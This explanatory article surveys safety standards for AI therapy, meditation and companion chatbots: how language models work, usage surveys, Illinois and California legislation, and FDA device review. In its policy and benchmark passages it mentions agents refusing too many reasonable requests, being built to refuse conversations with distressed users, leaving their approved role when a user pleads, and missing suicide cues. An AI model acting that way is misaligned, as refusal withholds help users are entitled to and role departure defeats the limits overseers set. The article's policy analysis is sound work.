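# Safety standards for AI systems that deliver therapy, meditation and other psychological interventions

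## The products and the decisions a safety standard has to make

Safety standards for psychological software are the laws, regulatory policies, professional rules and technical requirements that govern programs offering therapy, meditation guidance or emotional support. Many of these programs now hold open-ended conversations with users, often with no clinician or meditation teacher present. Regulators, clinicians and developers disagree about how strict the standards should be, partly because they have different products in mind.

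### The products

A scripted chatbot sends its users text that people wrote beforehand. Woebot, which launched in 2017, worked largely this way. Its software sorted each message into a category and replied with prepared text, often an exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy (a treatment that works on the links between thoughts, feelings and behaviour). The company closed the app in June 2025.

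A therapy agent is conversational software built or sold to deliver psychological treatment or something close to it. The newer ones run on large language models, which generate each reply from scratch. Researchers at Dartmouth College developed one such agent, Therabot, and trained it on therapy dialogues written for the purpose.

Most meditation apps play recordings. The Healthy Minds Program combines guided meditations with short podcast-style lessons, in four modules on awareness, connection, insight and purpose. *MindfulAgents* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial apps have added AI mainly to recommend recordings from a catalogue. The paper's own system, also named MindfulAgents, is a meditation agent, meaning software that generates or adapts the guidance itself. One component holds templates vetted by meditation experts, another asks about the user's mood and past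 practice, and a third writes a session from the templates and the user's answers.

A companion chatbot offers a continuing social or emotional relationship. On Character.AI, for example, users talk with fictional characters, many of them created by other users. People use a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT for many different tasks, including drafting a letter, fixing a spreadsheet or talking about a divorce.

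These categories reflect the maker's purpose, but users can put a product to other uses. Someone can treat ChatGPT as a companion or ask a Character.AI persona for therapy. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* (Brenner, Gutwald and colleagues, 2026) points out that clinicians also use AI tools for note-taking and decision support. With those tools, though, a professional stands between the software and the patient.

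### How a language model produces a reply

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it calculates how probable each possible next token is. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, then train it further on examples of good replies and ratings of replies.

When a user sends a message, the software gives the model the conversation so far, along with any standing instructions from the company that runs the product. The model calculates the probabilities, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Suppose the reply so far is "It sounds as if you have had a hard". The model might give "day" a probability of 50%, "week" 30% and "time" 10% (the numbers are invented), with the rest spread thinly over thousands of other tokens. If *c* stands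 for the conversation and *t*₁ to *t*ₙ for the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

P(*t*₁ | *c*) × P(*t*₂ | *c*, *t*₁) × … × P(*t*ₙ | *c*, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁).

The software usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same message can get different replies. And *c* contains the earlier conversation, so the reply to a user's fortieth message can depend on the previous thirty-nine.

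Nobody can check all of a language model's possible outputs in advance. A meditation teacher can listen to every track in an app before release, and users then hear exactly what the teacher approved, although an approved track can still be wrong for a particular listener. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a language model has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far more sensible ones than any team could read.

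Developers therefore test samples. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that in more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated model's replies met the company's own criteria 91% of the time, compared with 77% for its predecessor. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. Rating replies also involves judgment, and clinicians who did so agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

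Developers can also narrow the model's likely output, as MindfulAgents does with expert templates. Wu and colleagues treat variation and hallucination (fluent output that is false or made up) as safety risks. They cite an earlier personalised meditation system that users rated no better than versions without AI, largely because it hallucinated so often. Templates reduce the problem, but the model still generates the final wording of each session.

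### How many people use them

The ten most popular meditation apps have together passed 300 million downloads, according to *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training* (Goldberg and colleagues, 2026). Download counts are a poor measure of practice, however, because many people soon stop. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 26 popular apps in which about 95% of active users stopped within the first month.

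The best figures on chatbot use come from surveys, and they vary with the question asked. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026. Of these, 16% had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year (28% among those under 30), and 9% had used it to talk through personal concerns as they might with a companion. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that, in February 2026, 10% of US adults said they ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Looking up the symptoms of depression counts towards KFF's 16% but probably not towards Pew's 10%, which may explain much of the gap.

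Other surveys give larger percentages because they count only people who already use AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of adult users of generative AI had turned to it for this kind of help. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of US adults use chatbots. A third of that half would be about a sixth of all adults, which is close to KFF's result.

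Young people in the United States use chatbots this way more than adults in general do. *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (RAND, 2026) reports that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 did so in November 2025, or about 8.2 million people, up from 13.1% a year earlier. About the same share had received counselling from a professional. The share appears much lower in England, where *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports nearly 3% of the adolescents surveyed. Differences in age range and question wording could explain some of the gap, so the two results are a poor basis for comparing the countries.

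The surveys agree more closely on who these users are. In the study that Gawel describes, the share rose to almost half among AI users in severe psychological distress. Times Higher Education's *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help* (2026) reports a University of Bath study in which one in four students turned to chatbots for this help and those with the lowest wellbeing were more likely to rely on them. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. A standard that assumed users were healthy and could see a doctor would be wrong about many of them.

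Small percentages also become large numbers at this scale. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that this meant 1.2 million and 560,000 people, based on the 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* has since put the user base at more than 1 billion. If the shares have held, the numbers are now at least 1.5 million and 700,000 a week, though OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and count.

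### Terms that decide cases

In US law, a medical device is roughly a product that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease. Software can qualify, in which case the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. Whether it qualifies depends on its intended use, the purpose its maker claims for it. If two companies sold nearly identical programs, one as a treatment for depression and the other as help with everyday stress, only the first would clearly be selling a medical device.

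Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told an FDA advisory committee on 6 November 2025 that there is a "gray space" between wellness apps and prescription digital therapeutics (software treatments that a clinician prescribes), where companies market a product for one purpose and people use it for another (Craven, 2025, *Medical groups make recommendations for FDA regulation of genAI mental health devices*). She cited a survey in which 48.7% of US respondents with a mental health condition had used a language model for psychological support within the past year. General-purpose assistants are the hardest case. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as therapy but has written that it can offer "a supportive space for people to process what they’re feeling".

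Goldberg and colleagues define an adverse experience as a distressing experience that occurs in the context of meditation, and an adverse effect as a negative experience or consequence that meditation caused. The same distinction works for therapy. Suppose a student starts meditating during exams and begins to have panic attacks. The attacks are an adverse experience whatever caused them, but they are an adverse effect only if the student would not have had them without meditating, which the student can't know.

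Researchers try to settle such questions with a randomised trial, which assigns people to groups by chance so that, on average, the groups differ only in what they receive. Often one group is a waitlist control, which gets nothing until the trial ends. A trial can test only the difference between the groups it randomises. In one of the trials that Goldberg and colleagues analysed, students used the Healthy Minds Program for two weeks, in either two 10-minute sessions or one 20-minute session a day. Comparing these groups can show whether the schedule matters, but it cannot by itself show whether meditation causes distress, because both groups received the meditations.

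Escalation means passing a user at risk from the software to a human or an emergency service. People often use the word loosely. In October 2025, OpenAI announced changes that included wider access to crisis hotlines and the re-routing of sensitive conversations to safer models. A hotline connects the user to a human only if the user calls, and re-routing only moves the conversation to another model.

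### Four decisions

Any standard has to specify who may offer the product. It could allow anyone, only companies with a regulator's authorisation, or only licensed clinicians who use the software as a tool. For meditation, the provider could be a qualified teacher. The standard also has to specify whether it covers only products that claim to give therapy or any program that people use for it, since the narrower scope may miss ChatGPT.

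A standard also has to decide what evidence a maker needs before release. At the FDA meeting, Wright asked for stronger requirements, and Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said that no high-quality evidence yet showed current generative models to be effective in mental health care, according to Craven. Language models make this decision harder because a company can change the product substantially without changing its name. On one set of difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI scored an earlier version of GPT-5 at 27% and the October 2025 update at 92%, so a regulator could have learned little about either version from a trial of the other.

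Testing before release also cannot rule out rare failures. If a developer runs 1,000 representative conversations and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval by the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of tests). Among 1.5 million people at risk, with one conversation each, that rate would mean 4,500 failures. So a standard also has to say whether the maker monitors conversations during use, when the software must stop or escalate, and who responds. Checking messages one at a time may not be enough, since OpenAI acknowledged in May 2026 that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across many messages. A standard also can't count on family or clinicians to notice trouble, because 63% of the young people in the RAND survey who sought mental health advice from chatbots had told nobody about it.

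Finally, a standard has to decide who is responsible for harm. It could be the company that trained the model, the company that built a product on it, or a clinician who recommended it. If none of them is liable, the injured user bears the loss. Trainum told the FDA committee that physicians bear the greatest liability risk when regulators give no guidance, and that developers should be accountable too. Plaintiffs have begun to raise the question in court. Brenner and colleagues describe a complaint against OpenAI, dated 12 May 2026, that alleges harm to a person with a history of substance use who relied on a chatbot's advice. No court findings support the allegations.

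### Four positions

Four positions on these decisions recur in the debate. A person could combine some of them, for example by wanting strict rules for therapy agents and light ones for meditation recordings.

- **Licensed professionals:** Only licensed people should provide therapy, with software at most assisting them, a line that Illinois has partly written into law.
- **Medical devices:** A company may offer a therapy agent once it has shown a regulator that the agent is safe and effective for a stated use.
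- **Consumer rules:** Products for general wellbeing should stay on open sale, as the FDA's general wellness policy largely allows, with consumer law to deal with false claims and unsafe design.
- **A human teacher:** Contemplative practice needs a person who knows the student and can change or stop the practice when it goes badly.

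## The case for reserving therapy to licensed professionals

People who would reserve therapy to licensed professionals argue that bad therapy can harm patients. A therapist who overlooks a patient's plan for suicide, or who goes along with a delusion, can leave the patient worse off than having no therapist. Patients also struggle to protect themselves, because they usually can't tell in advance whether a therapist is competent, and someone with severe depression may not be able to tell afterwards either.

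States license therapists so that patients don't have to judge them unaided. A therapist has to show training and supervised practice before treating people alone, takes on duties such as confidentiality, and can lose the licence for serious misconduct. A licensing board checks therapists' qualifications and hears complaints.

On this view, software has no place in the licensing system. In an analysis of a Californian bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026), a legislative committee points out that chatbots, unlike licensed professionals, have no legal duty to report a danger to the user or to others. According to the same document, the bill's sponsors argued that AI tools lack a clinician's training, clinical judgment and ethical accountability. No board can call a language model to a hearing or suspend it from practice. Software may therefore help a clinician but not treat anyone.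 Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote the bill, called AI "a tool in the hands of licensed professionals" in his office's release, *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*.

Software holds no licence under current law, but a legislature could change that. A regulator could authorise a therapy agent for sale and withdraw the authorisation if the agent injured people, much as the FDA can with a device. Supporters of the restriction therefore also need to argue that treatment requires a person who judges each case and is accountable for the result. Ben Eichert of the National Union of Healthcare Workers came close to arguing this when he described a trained therapist's judgment as the foundation of care.

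Some supporters also have jobs to protect. The National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025) lists protecting the jobs of behavioural health providers among the aims of the Illinois law. According to *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026), Padilla has argued that his bill would stop AI from replacing licensed professionals. This self-interest is a reason to want evidence about patients as well as statements from professional associations, but it doesn't refute the supporters' arguments, and the companies on the other side have money at stake too.

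### The Illinois law

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on 4 August 2025, when Governor JB Pritzker signed it. It bars any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, expressly including therapy through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. The word "improve" makes this definition very wide, since the maker of a sleep app could say that the app improves users' mental health.

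Clinicians may still use AI for administrative support, such as scheduling, billing and messages about logistics. They may also use it for supplementary support, such as keeping therapy notes, analysing anonymised data on clients' progress (which a professional has to review) and finding outside services for a client. Before using AI to record or transcribe a session, the clinician must tell the client in writing that it will be used and for what purpose, and obtain consent. Clicking "accept" on general terms of use does not count as consent. The clinician stays fully responsible for whatever the software produces.

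A clinician may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the clinician reviews and approves it. A psychologist in Chicago could therefore use software to write up a session, but could not have it text the client an exercise for panic attacks, even if the psychologist read the exchange afterward.

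Read literally, the ban on detecting mental states would stop the psychologist from using software to flag a client's message as possibly suicidal. Teladoc Health, an online care company, raised the same problem about the Californian bill. It argued that an earlier state law on companion chatbots required software to detect suicidal users, which the new bill would forbid.

The Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the Illinois Act. It can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each one, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act does not define what counts as one violation. For an app with 5,000 users in Illinois, the maximum would be $10,000 if the whole product counted as a single violation and $50 million if each user counted as a separate one. The Act does not give injured users a right to sue.

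There is little evidence on whether the law has protected anyone. The Medical Board of California, which licenses doctors, asked in 2026 for any reports or studies on the law's effects and doubted whether enough time had passed to assess them. Product closures are also hard to interpret. Woebot's app, for example, closed about five weeks before Pritzker signed the Act. A count of fines would not settle the question either, because a law can work by deterring companies from launching a product. It would be more useful to know what Illinois residents did when they lost access to a therapy agent. Some may have found a clinician, but others may have turned to ChatGPT or gone without help.

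### Banning treatment and banning the claim

Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). News reports often call the laws that touch on therapy "bans". *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

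A state can ban software from delivering therapy, ban companies from claiming that their software is a therapist, or do both. Illinois and Nevada do both. Nevada's Assembly Bill 406 of 2025 prohibits companies from offering a system programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, and from representing their system as able to give such care. The law sets a maximum penalty of $15,000 per violation and allows clinicians to use AI for administrative work. Tennessee's 2026 law covers only advertising and representation. A company could comply in Tennessee by removing the word "therapist" from its marketing without changing the software, but the same software could still be illegal in Illinois.

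Since 2025, California's Assembly Bill 489 has prohibited AI systems from misrepresenting themselves as licensed health professionals, and licensing boards can act against the companies that develop or deploy them. Such a rule is fairly easy to apply to an advertisement but harder to apply to a fictional character. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) describes a chatbot character named "Psychologist" that presents itself as an expert in empathy and active listening. A user could reasonably take the name as a claim to be qualified, but the company could answer that everyone knows the character is fictional.

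A ban on claiming that an AI system provides therapy protects people from deception, which most participants in this debate would accept as a proper aim of law. It does much less to address the concern behind licensing. If the danger comes from incompetent treatment, the same conversation is just as dangerous when it isn't called therapy, except for users who are more cautious without that label.

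### California's Senate Bill 903

Padilla introduced Senate Bill 903 (SB 903) in January 2026 and modelled it on the Illinois Act. His office's release gave three main reasons: more people were turning to chatbots for mental health support, companies had begun to sell "AI therapists", and clinicians reported that such products could recommend the wrong treatment, encourage over-reliance and miss cues such as tone of voice. The state's associations for psychologists and for marriage and family therapists co-sponsored the bill. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists the board's August position as "support if amended".

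The early version of the bill, like the Illinois Act, would have barred anyone without a licence from offering therapy, including through AI. By September the bill was narrower. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), would have prohibited companies from advertising or purporting to offer psychotherapy through a companion chatbot. It defined psychotherapy as services to diagnose or treat a mental health or substance use disorder, omitting the word "improve" from the Illinois Act's definition, and did not restrict general wellness education.

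The bill's other main rule concerned AI that providers use in psychotherapy or in screening people for it. Without review and approval by a licensed professional, such software could not:

- make therapeutic decisions
- hold therapeutic conversations with patients
- produce diagnoses, assessment results or treatment plans
- detect emotions or mental states
- decide how urgently someone needs care.

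A clinic's software could still have given a patient a standard depression questionnaire, added up the score and sent it to a clinician. It could not have used the score to put the patient on a waiting list for routine care without a clinician's approval. Software could also have advised someone who described serious mental health problems to see a professional. Licensing boards would have enforced these rules, including through court injunctions. An employer that required or authorised a tool would have been responsible for deploying it lawfully.

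Technology companies and some health provider organisations opposed the bill. Teladoc argued that licensed clinicians should choose their own tools, and that the bill would restrict intake questionnaires and the AI-assisted journals that patients keep between sessions. ATA Action, a telehealth lobbying group, made similar points. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the California Medical Association and the California Hospital Association also opposed it. The dispute was therefore partly among professionals, over how much licensed clinicians should be allowed to delegate.

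The bill passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, as LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026) records. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he objected to the breadth of the restrictions, including the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening decisions. He invited legislators to keep working on ways to preserve professional judgment without all of the bill's requirements.

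Newsom did sign Assembly Bill 1979 (AB 1979), which follows the same principle in a milder form. According to Nonalgorithmic, the law requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve a clinician's independent judgment when software informs care. It also bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves to a licensed person, and it brings health care chatbots under the state's medical confidentiality law. Newsom also signed a law on companion chatbots for minors on 10 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). After the veto of SB 903, California has the principle that clinicians keep their judgment, but not that bill's detailed list of what software may not do.

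Newsom vetoed Assembly Bill 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation when they overrode the advice of clinical software. He objected that it would have the state's Labor Commissioner deciding questions about clinical standards. Nonalgorithmic points out that giving the clinician the final word does not settle what happens when the clinician resists a system that the employer has bought and wants everyone to use. A hypothetical therapist who has to approve 200 AI drafts a day may also end up approving most of them unread, and the patient would then have a licensed professional in name only.

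### Software that never claims to be a therapist

Suppose a man in Chicago tells ChatGPT that he has hardly slept since his wife left, and ChatGPT suggests that he write down his worst thoughts each night and look for evidence against them, a standard exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy. Whether OpenAI has provided therapy under the Illinois Act depends on how a court reads the definition, which covers services "provided to" improve mental health. A court could take this to mean services that a company offers for that purpose, in which case OpenAI can say that it offers a general-purpose assistant. But if the court looks at what the reply does, it could find that OpenAI provided therapy.

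OpenAI might also rely on the Act's exemption for self-help materials and educational resources that are open to the public and do not purport to offer therapy. A book about insomnia plainly qualifies, but it is less clear that a reply written for one man about his marriage counts as "material."

Both readings create problems for supporters of the law. Under the narrow reading, the Act restricts mainly companies that build a product for therapy and say so, while people can keep using the assistants that many already turn to for support. That might remove some of the safer products, since scripted apps whose content professionals had assessed were unlikely to give dangerous replies, according to the committee's analysis of SB 903. Under the broad reading, every assistant risks breaking the law whenever a sad user asks for advice. Its maker might then have it refuse such conversations, including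 with some people who had finally told someone about their distress.

Supporters can reply that a law may deal with the clearest cases first. Unlike someone who complains to ChatGPT about a bad week, someone who pays for an "AI therapist" has been led to expect treatment, and may put off seeing a clinician as a result. This is a fair reason to treat false claims as the more urgent problem, but a law against them would not cover most use of chatbots for mental health.

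### Clergy and peers

Illinois exempts religious counselling and peer support, and SB 903 would have done the same. Clergy may counsel a suicidal parishioner without a therapist's licence if the counselling is explicitly faith-based and they do not present it as therapy. People who have lived through mental illness or addiction may offer encouragement and guidance, but not clinical intervention.

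These exemptions are hard to reconcile with the claim that conversation about mental illness is too dangerous for anyone without a licence, since a priest can also give disastrous advice about depression. The Act's stated reason for them is respect for individual choice and access to community-based and faith-based support. Supporters could add that a priest or a peer is still a person, who can notice that something is wrong, call the next day and feel responsible. If so, the objection to software is more that it isn't a person than that it lacks a licence.

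The exemptions do not clearly extend to software that imitates these people. The Act defines religious counselling as given by clergy and religious leaders, and peer support as given by individuals with "lived experience". A chatbot in the role of a pastor is neither a religious leader nor a person with lived experience, so to be exempt it would have to qualify as self-help material, which raises the same question as the man's conversation with ChatGPT.

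### People who have no clinician

Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to Padilla's own release. Robert Boykin of TechNet, a technology trade group, said that SB 903 would put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of tools that help patients reach care faster. He was objecting to the bill's effect on intake and screening, but the objection applies more strongly to treatment. Allowing only licensed people to provide treatment does not by itself increase their number. The rule may most hurt the people who already turn to AI most for mental health advice, such as the uninsured adults in KFF's poll.

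One reply is that AI can ease the shortage by helping therapists with notes and billing, which the committee's analysis suggested might let them see more patients. That is plausible, but a few more appointments a week at an existing clinic will not help someone who lives three hours away or can't pay.

Supporters also reply that a shortage of therapists does not make a dangerous treatment safe. States do not let untrained people perform surgery in counties without surgeons, and supporters see no reason to treat psychotherapy differently. But amateur surgery is almost certainly worse than waiting for a surgeon. Whether a therapy agent is worse than no treatment is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between mild anxiety and psychosis. Supporters compare software with a competent therapist, but where therapists are scarce, the realistic alternative may be no treatment.

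SB 903 contained a possible compromise, an exception for products that the FDA had approved or cleared. Legislators had deleted the exception, but they restored it in the final text after ATA Action complained. It would have let software hold therapeutic conversations without a professional approving them, if the FDA had cleared the software for that purpose and it complied with federal health privacy law. For these conversations, the exception gives up the claim that only a licensed person may treat, and relies on the FDA's review of the product instead of a practitioner's license. Diagnoses and treatment plans would still have needed a clinician's approval.

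## The case for authorising therapy agents as medical devices

SB 903's exception for FDA-cleared software would have covered no generative therapy agents, at least at first. In *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a status page published by an app company, Moen (2026) counted 1,614 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list as of 29 September 2026, none of which was a generative product for a mental health condition.

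People who favour device regulation want some therapy agents added to that list, but only after review. Before selling an antidepressant, a drug company has to show that it does more good than harm in people with a named illness, even if customers like it. Supporters see no reason to ask less of software that treats the same illness. Patients have trouble judging whether an agent or a therapist has helped them, because depression often lifts without treatment. A controlled trial can measure the effect much more reliably, but few companies will pay for one unless they have to.

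A regulator can also authorise an agent with conditions. It can limit the agent to adults with mild depression, require a prescription, specify the warnings on the label, make the company report injuries and withdraw the product if too many occur. A licensing law that allows only people to provide treatment leaves no such option. The case for authorisation depends on whether the regulator can tell safe agents from dangerous ones. If it can, authorised agents could treat some of the patients who have no clinician, and dangerous agents would stay off the market.

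### Routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk and generally lets makers sell the lowest-risk ones without prior review. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper for its advisory committee, describes the routes for the rest. Under the 510(k) route, the maker of a low- or moderate-risk device shows that it is as safe and effective as a similar device already legally on sale, called the predicate. If such a device has no predicate, the maker can use the De Novo route, which creates a new device type that later products can cite as a predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the maker has to prove safety and effectiveness without relying on a predicate.

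The FDA can attach special controls to a type of device, such as requirements for clinical data, software testing and particular warnings. Stanza is a prescription program that gives a form of cognitive behavioural therapy to adults with fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition. People with severe untreated depression or at risk of self-harm should not use it, according to a copy of the FDA's record kept by the consultancy Innolitics. In 2026 the FDA cleared Motivista, a smartphone treatment for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia (such as loss of motivation), through the 510(k) route. Patients use it alongside outpatient care managed by a clinician, according to *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms* (Kuntz, 2026). By November 2025 the FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, most of them on prescription and none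 using AI.

A language model is hard to compare with a scripted program under the 510(k) route, even if both offer cognitive behavioural therapy for depression, because reviewers can't read every reply the model might give. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, told the advisory committee that 510(k) review was inappropriate for AI mental health tools and that the other two routes should require randomised trials. But the FDA compares devices' technology as well as their purpose, so it could refuse to accept the scripted program as a predicate.

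The FDA has already cleared one device that uses a language model, though not for mental health. UpDoc, a voice agent for patients, received 510(k) clearance in December 2025. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. This design lets reviewers check the medical decisions separately from the conversation. In a therapy agent, the conversation is the treatment, so much less can be specified in advance.

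### The advisory committee's hypothetical agent

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, to consider a hypothetical product. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a patient with major depressive disorder who keeps refusing therapy but is willing to try software. A clinician prescribes the product, an agent built on a large language model, and the patient uses it at home. It is for adults aged 22 and over who are not in therapy.

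The committee expected such an agent to give people earlier and wider access to treatment, particularly in rural areas. It also expected the agent to make things up, to perform worse over time as the model or its users changed, and to miss cues that a human therapist would catch. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the official minutes, also records concerns about privacy, bias and dependence.

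Members wanted a clinician to examine the patient fully before prescribing the agent, partly to find any physical causes of the symptoms. The clinician and patient should also agree in advance what to do if the symptoms got worse. The app could have a single-tap button for emergency help and regularly remind users what it was for. Its label should make clear that the user was not talking to a human therapist, state who could prescribe the agent and for what, and warn against overuse.

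Several people at the meeting doubted that warnings would achieve much. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association noted that people often ignore frequent alerts. Tom Maddox argued that reminders alone can't overcome the tendency to trust automated systems, and that regulators may need to limit what such systems do. Zuckerman thought that patients who avoid therapy, like the one in the FDA's scenario, were unlikely to heed the warnings.

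The committee also doubted that waitlist controls were good enough for trials of these products. People on a waitlist know they are getting nothing. If the people using the agent improve more, the cause may be the therapy, but it may also be the attention, the hope of getting better or the habit of describing their day. Members asked for stronger comparisons, participants who resembled real patients, and measures of daily functioning as well as symptoms. They also wanted trials to count the safety events an agent missed.

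The FDA's briefing paper notes that people in mental health trials often improve on a placebo, so trials typically use a sham or active control. A sham app matches the real one in everything except the ingredient meant to treat the illness. This is feasible for a program of set exercises but harder for a therapy agent, because a chatbot that listens politely and offers no therapy may still comfort people. A trial against such a chatbot would test the therapeutic technique, but a patient deciding whether to use the agent would want to know its whole effect, including any comfort from being listened to.

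The FDA then supposed that the manufacturer wanted to widen its market, first by selling the agent over the counter to people diagnosed with depression, then by letting it diagnose depression itself, and finally by letting it diagnose and treat several conditions related to sadness. The committee thought each step added risk. It would consider over-the-counter sale only for mild depression, and only with evidence as strong as for supervised use and a reliable check that the buyer had the diagnosis. Members judged that AI at the time could not reliably rule out other illnesses, assess severity or detect suicidality, all of which a diagnosis requires.

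They were even more cautious about patients aged 21 and under. They wanted large trials for this group, run with child specialists, and continuous oversight by a clinician even when the agent was prescribed. They were strongly uncomfortable with letting young people use the agent over the counter or without a clinician.

Nicholas Jacobson, whose team at Dartmouth developed Therabot, warned the committee against rules that allowed only prescription use or covered only one diagnosis at a time. He argued that many patients have more than one disorder and that huge numbers of people already use unregulated language models. Jacobson builds these products, but his concern is valid regardless. The version of the agent that the committee found most acceptable requires a thorough examination by a clinician, which many people lack, while the patient in the scenario could use ChatGPT immediately without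 one.

### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a 30-page discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices of every kind. The agency's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to adopt its ideas. Comments closed on 19 October, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds. The law firm Covington, in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), says formal policy could be months or years away and points out that the FDA took years to produce the main guidance after issuing a similar paper on AI devices in 2019.

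**Risk.** The paper would grade each function of a product by how independently it acts and by how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) sets out four levels of independence:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Information that does not direct the user | A score for the risk of future heart disease |
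| Information that directs the user to act | A strong recommendation to seek emergency care |
| Action under a clinician's supervision | Starting a set of clinical orders that a clinician oversees |
| Fully autonomous action | Prescribing a drug with no clinician involved |

The severity of a possible mistake matters as much as the level. Advice about a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice about whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, even though both are only advice.

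A therapy agent could move across this grid within one conversation. Suppose a man asks for help with sleeping, mentions twenty minutes later that he has given away his dog, and the agent tells him he seems to be coping well. A wrong answer about sleep would have done him little harm, but missing a warning sign of suicide could lead to his death. For this reason, the FDA is considering whether to evaluate conversational products on whole, realistic conversations. It is also considering whether to rate functions for patients as riskier than those for professionals, since patients are less able to spot a mistake. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a directive reply would not make it less directive.

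**Testing before release.** The FDA would assess products somewhat as medical boards assess doctors. No exam covers every patient a doctor will meet, so boards test a sample of knowledge and then require supervised practice. The equivalent of the exam is benchmarking, or running the product through standard tests. The law firm Wilson Sonsini stresses that the FDA would test the finished product, with its instructions and safeguards, because good scores for the underlying model reveal little about an agent built on it.

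Innolitics lists ten elements that benchmarks for therapy agents might cover. An agent could fail by escalating a crisis too slowly or by sending users to hospital regardless of need. It could also fail by leaving its approved role when a user pleads with it, or by refusing too many reasonable requests. Testers would repeat and rephrase questions, run long conversations, and compare results across dialects and levels of literacy.

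The paper describes five methods for clinical confirmation, the step after benchmarking. A company could run the agent on past patients' messages, run it alongside real care with its replies hidden, test it with trained actors, have clinicians judge real cases, or conduct a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial. The FDA suggests that some products may not need a prospective study. For a therapy agent, though, the cheaper methods leave out most of what matters. Old messages can show how the agent would reply, but not what the patient would have said next or whether the patient would have been less depressed two months later. A company that claims to treat depression should have to measure depression in people who use its product.

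The FDA also asks what to compare a product with, which could decide whether an agent passes. The options include a panel of clinicians, the performance of an ordinary clinician and the care, if any, that patients would otherwise get.

The paper's most contested idea is that the FDA might accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after release. Companies would repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review, strongly supports the trade, arguing that a study before release tests one version on one group of people, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the FDA has suggested such trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

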